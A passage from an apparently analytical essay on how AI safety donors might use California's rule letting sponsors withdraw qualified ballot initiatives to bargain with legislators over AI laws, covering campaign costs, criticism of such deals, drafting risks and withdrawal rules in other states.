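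Donors would also have to decide how to protect the resulting law. They could keep enough money to return to the ballot, as Mactaggart did, though they would have to wait two years for the next general election. Or they could ask legislators to put the compromise to voters as a constitutional amendment. Anti-tax groups got this in 2026, when they withdrew an initiative on local taxes and legislators put a milder amendment on the ballot. An amendment would make an AI law very hard to weaken, but also very hard to update.

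### What a credible threat costs

If bargaining works, donors avoid the cost of campaigning after the measure qualifies. For a 2028 audit measure, they would have spent about $17 million by then, roughly 40 percent of the $40 million cost of a full campaign. For a training cap, they would have spent about $24 million, roughly 20 percent of the $117 million budget.

These estimates assume that the campaign doesn't advertise before the deadline. Uber and the trial lawyers each spent tens of millions of dollars before they settled, far more than it costs to collect signatures. If AI companies began attacking the measure in the spring of 2028, donors might have to pay for early advertising to keep its poll numbers up.

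Making a deal before collecting signatures would be much cheaper. In CapRadio's *Competition winnows november ballot slightly* (2016), a Democratic consultant said that campaigns were settling with legislators to avoid spending tens of millions of dollars. Donors could seek a deal in 2027, once they had a poll and a draft. But filing an initiative costs very little, so legislators would want proof that the donors could pay for the rest of the campaign.

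### Extortion or a chance to fix mistakes

CalMatters' *Genteel extortion cancels three ballot measures* (2018) compared the June 2018 deals to unions' threats to delay construction projects with environmental lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2018) called the deals the latest display of money's power over policymaking. Few people can afford to qualify a measure, so the 2014 law mostly gives the rich extra bargaining power. AI safety donors would be using the same power, and critics would be right to point this out.

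Deals can also leave out people they affect. The cities that lost the power to tax soda had not sponsored a measure themselves. The hundreds of thousands of people who sign a petition may never get to vote on it, though petitions must now warn them that the proponents may withdraw the measure. Child-safety groups also complained of being left out when Common Sense Media negotiated with OpenAI without them. AI safety donors could avoid some of this resentment by agreeing on minimum terms with other groups before talks begin.

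Steinberg's defence is that opponents can always refuse a deal and let voters decide. The billionaire tax supports this, since Newsom refused and voters sided with him. Rob Lapsley, whose business group helped suggest the 2014 law and later used it to bargain over taxes, points out that sponsors have always used initiatives as leverage. That is true, but the threat is much stronger now that a vote is certain if there is no deal.

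Supporters of SB 1253 also expected it to reduce drafting errors, because sponsors could withdraw a flawed measure. The privacy act suggests that a hurried compromise can introduce new errors. Its drafters had more incentive to meet the deadline than to get the details right. AI safety sponsors could reduce this risk by giving legislators a complete draft bill with tested definitions in January, instead of writing one in the last week of June.

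Legislators have discussed changing the withdrawal rule since 2018, when Senate leader Toni Atkins was open to revisiting it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 684* (2020) proposed amending it. But legislators have mostly expanded the rule, to local measures in 2018 and to veto referendums in 2023. They evidently find deals useful too, so the rule will probably still be in place in 2028.

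### Other states

Ballotpedia's *States where qualified ballot initiatives can be withdrawn* lists only three other states, Colorado, Idaho and Nevada. Sponsors can withdraw a measure until 60 days before the election in Colorado and until 90 days before in Nevada. Idaho let a campaign withdraw a qualified measure in 2022.

In Nevada, a teachers' union qualified two tax initiatives, then agreed in 2021 to withdraw them as part of a compromise with legislators. The secretary of state argued that the constitution gave her no power to take them off the ballot, and the state's supreme court did not rule for the union until June 2022. Sponsors who plan to bargain in a state without a clear withdrawal law could face a similar delay.

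Michigan and Arizona, which look like better places than Colorado to try an AI measure, are not on Ballotpedia's list, so sponsors there would probably have to make any deal before their measure qualified.
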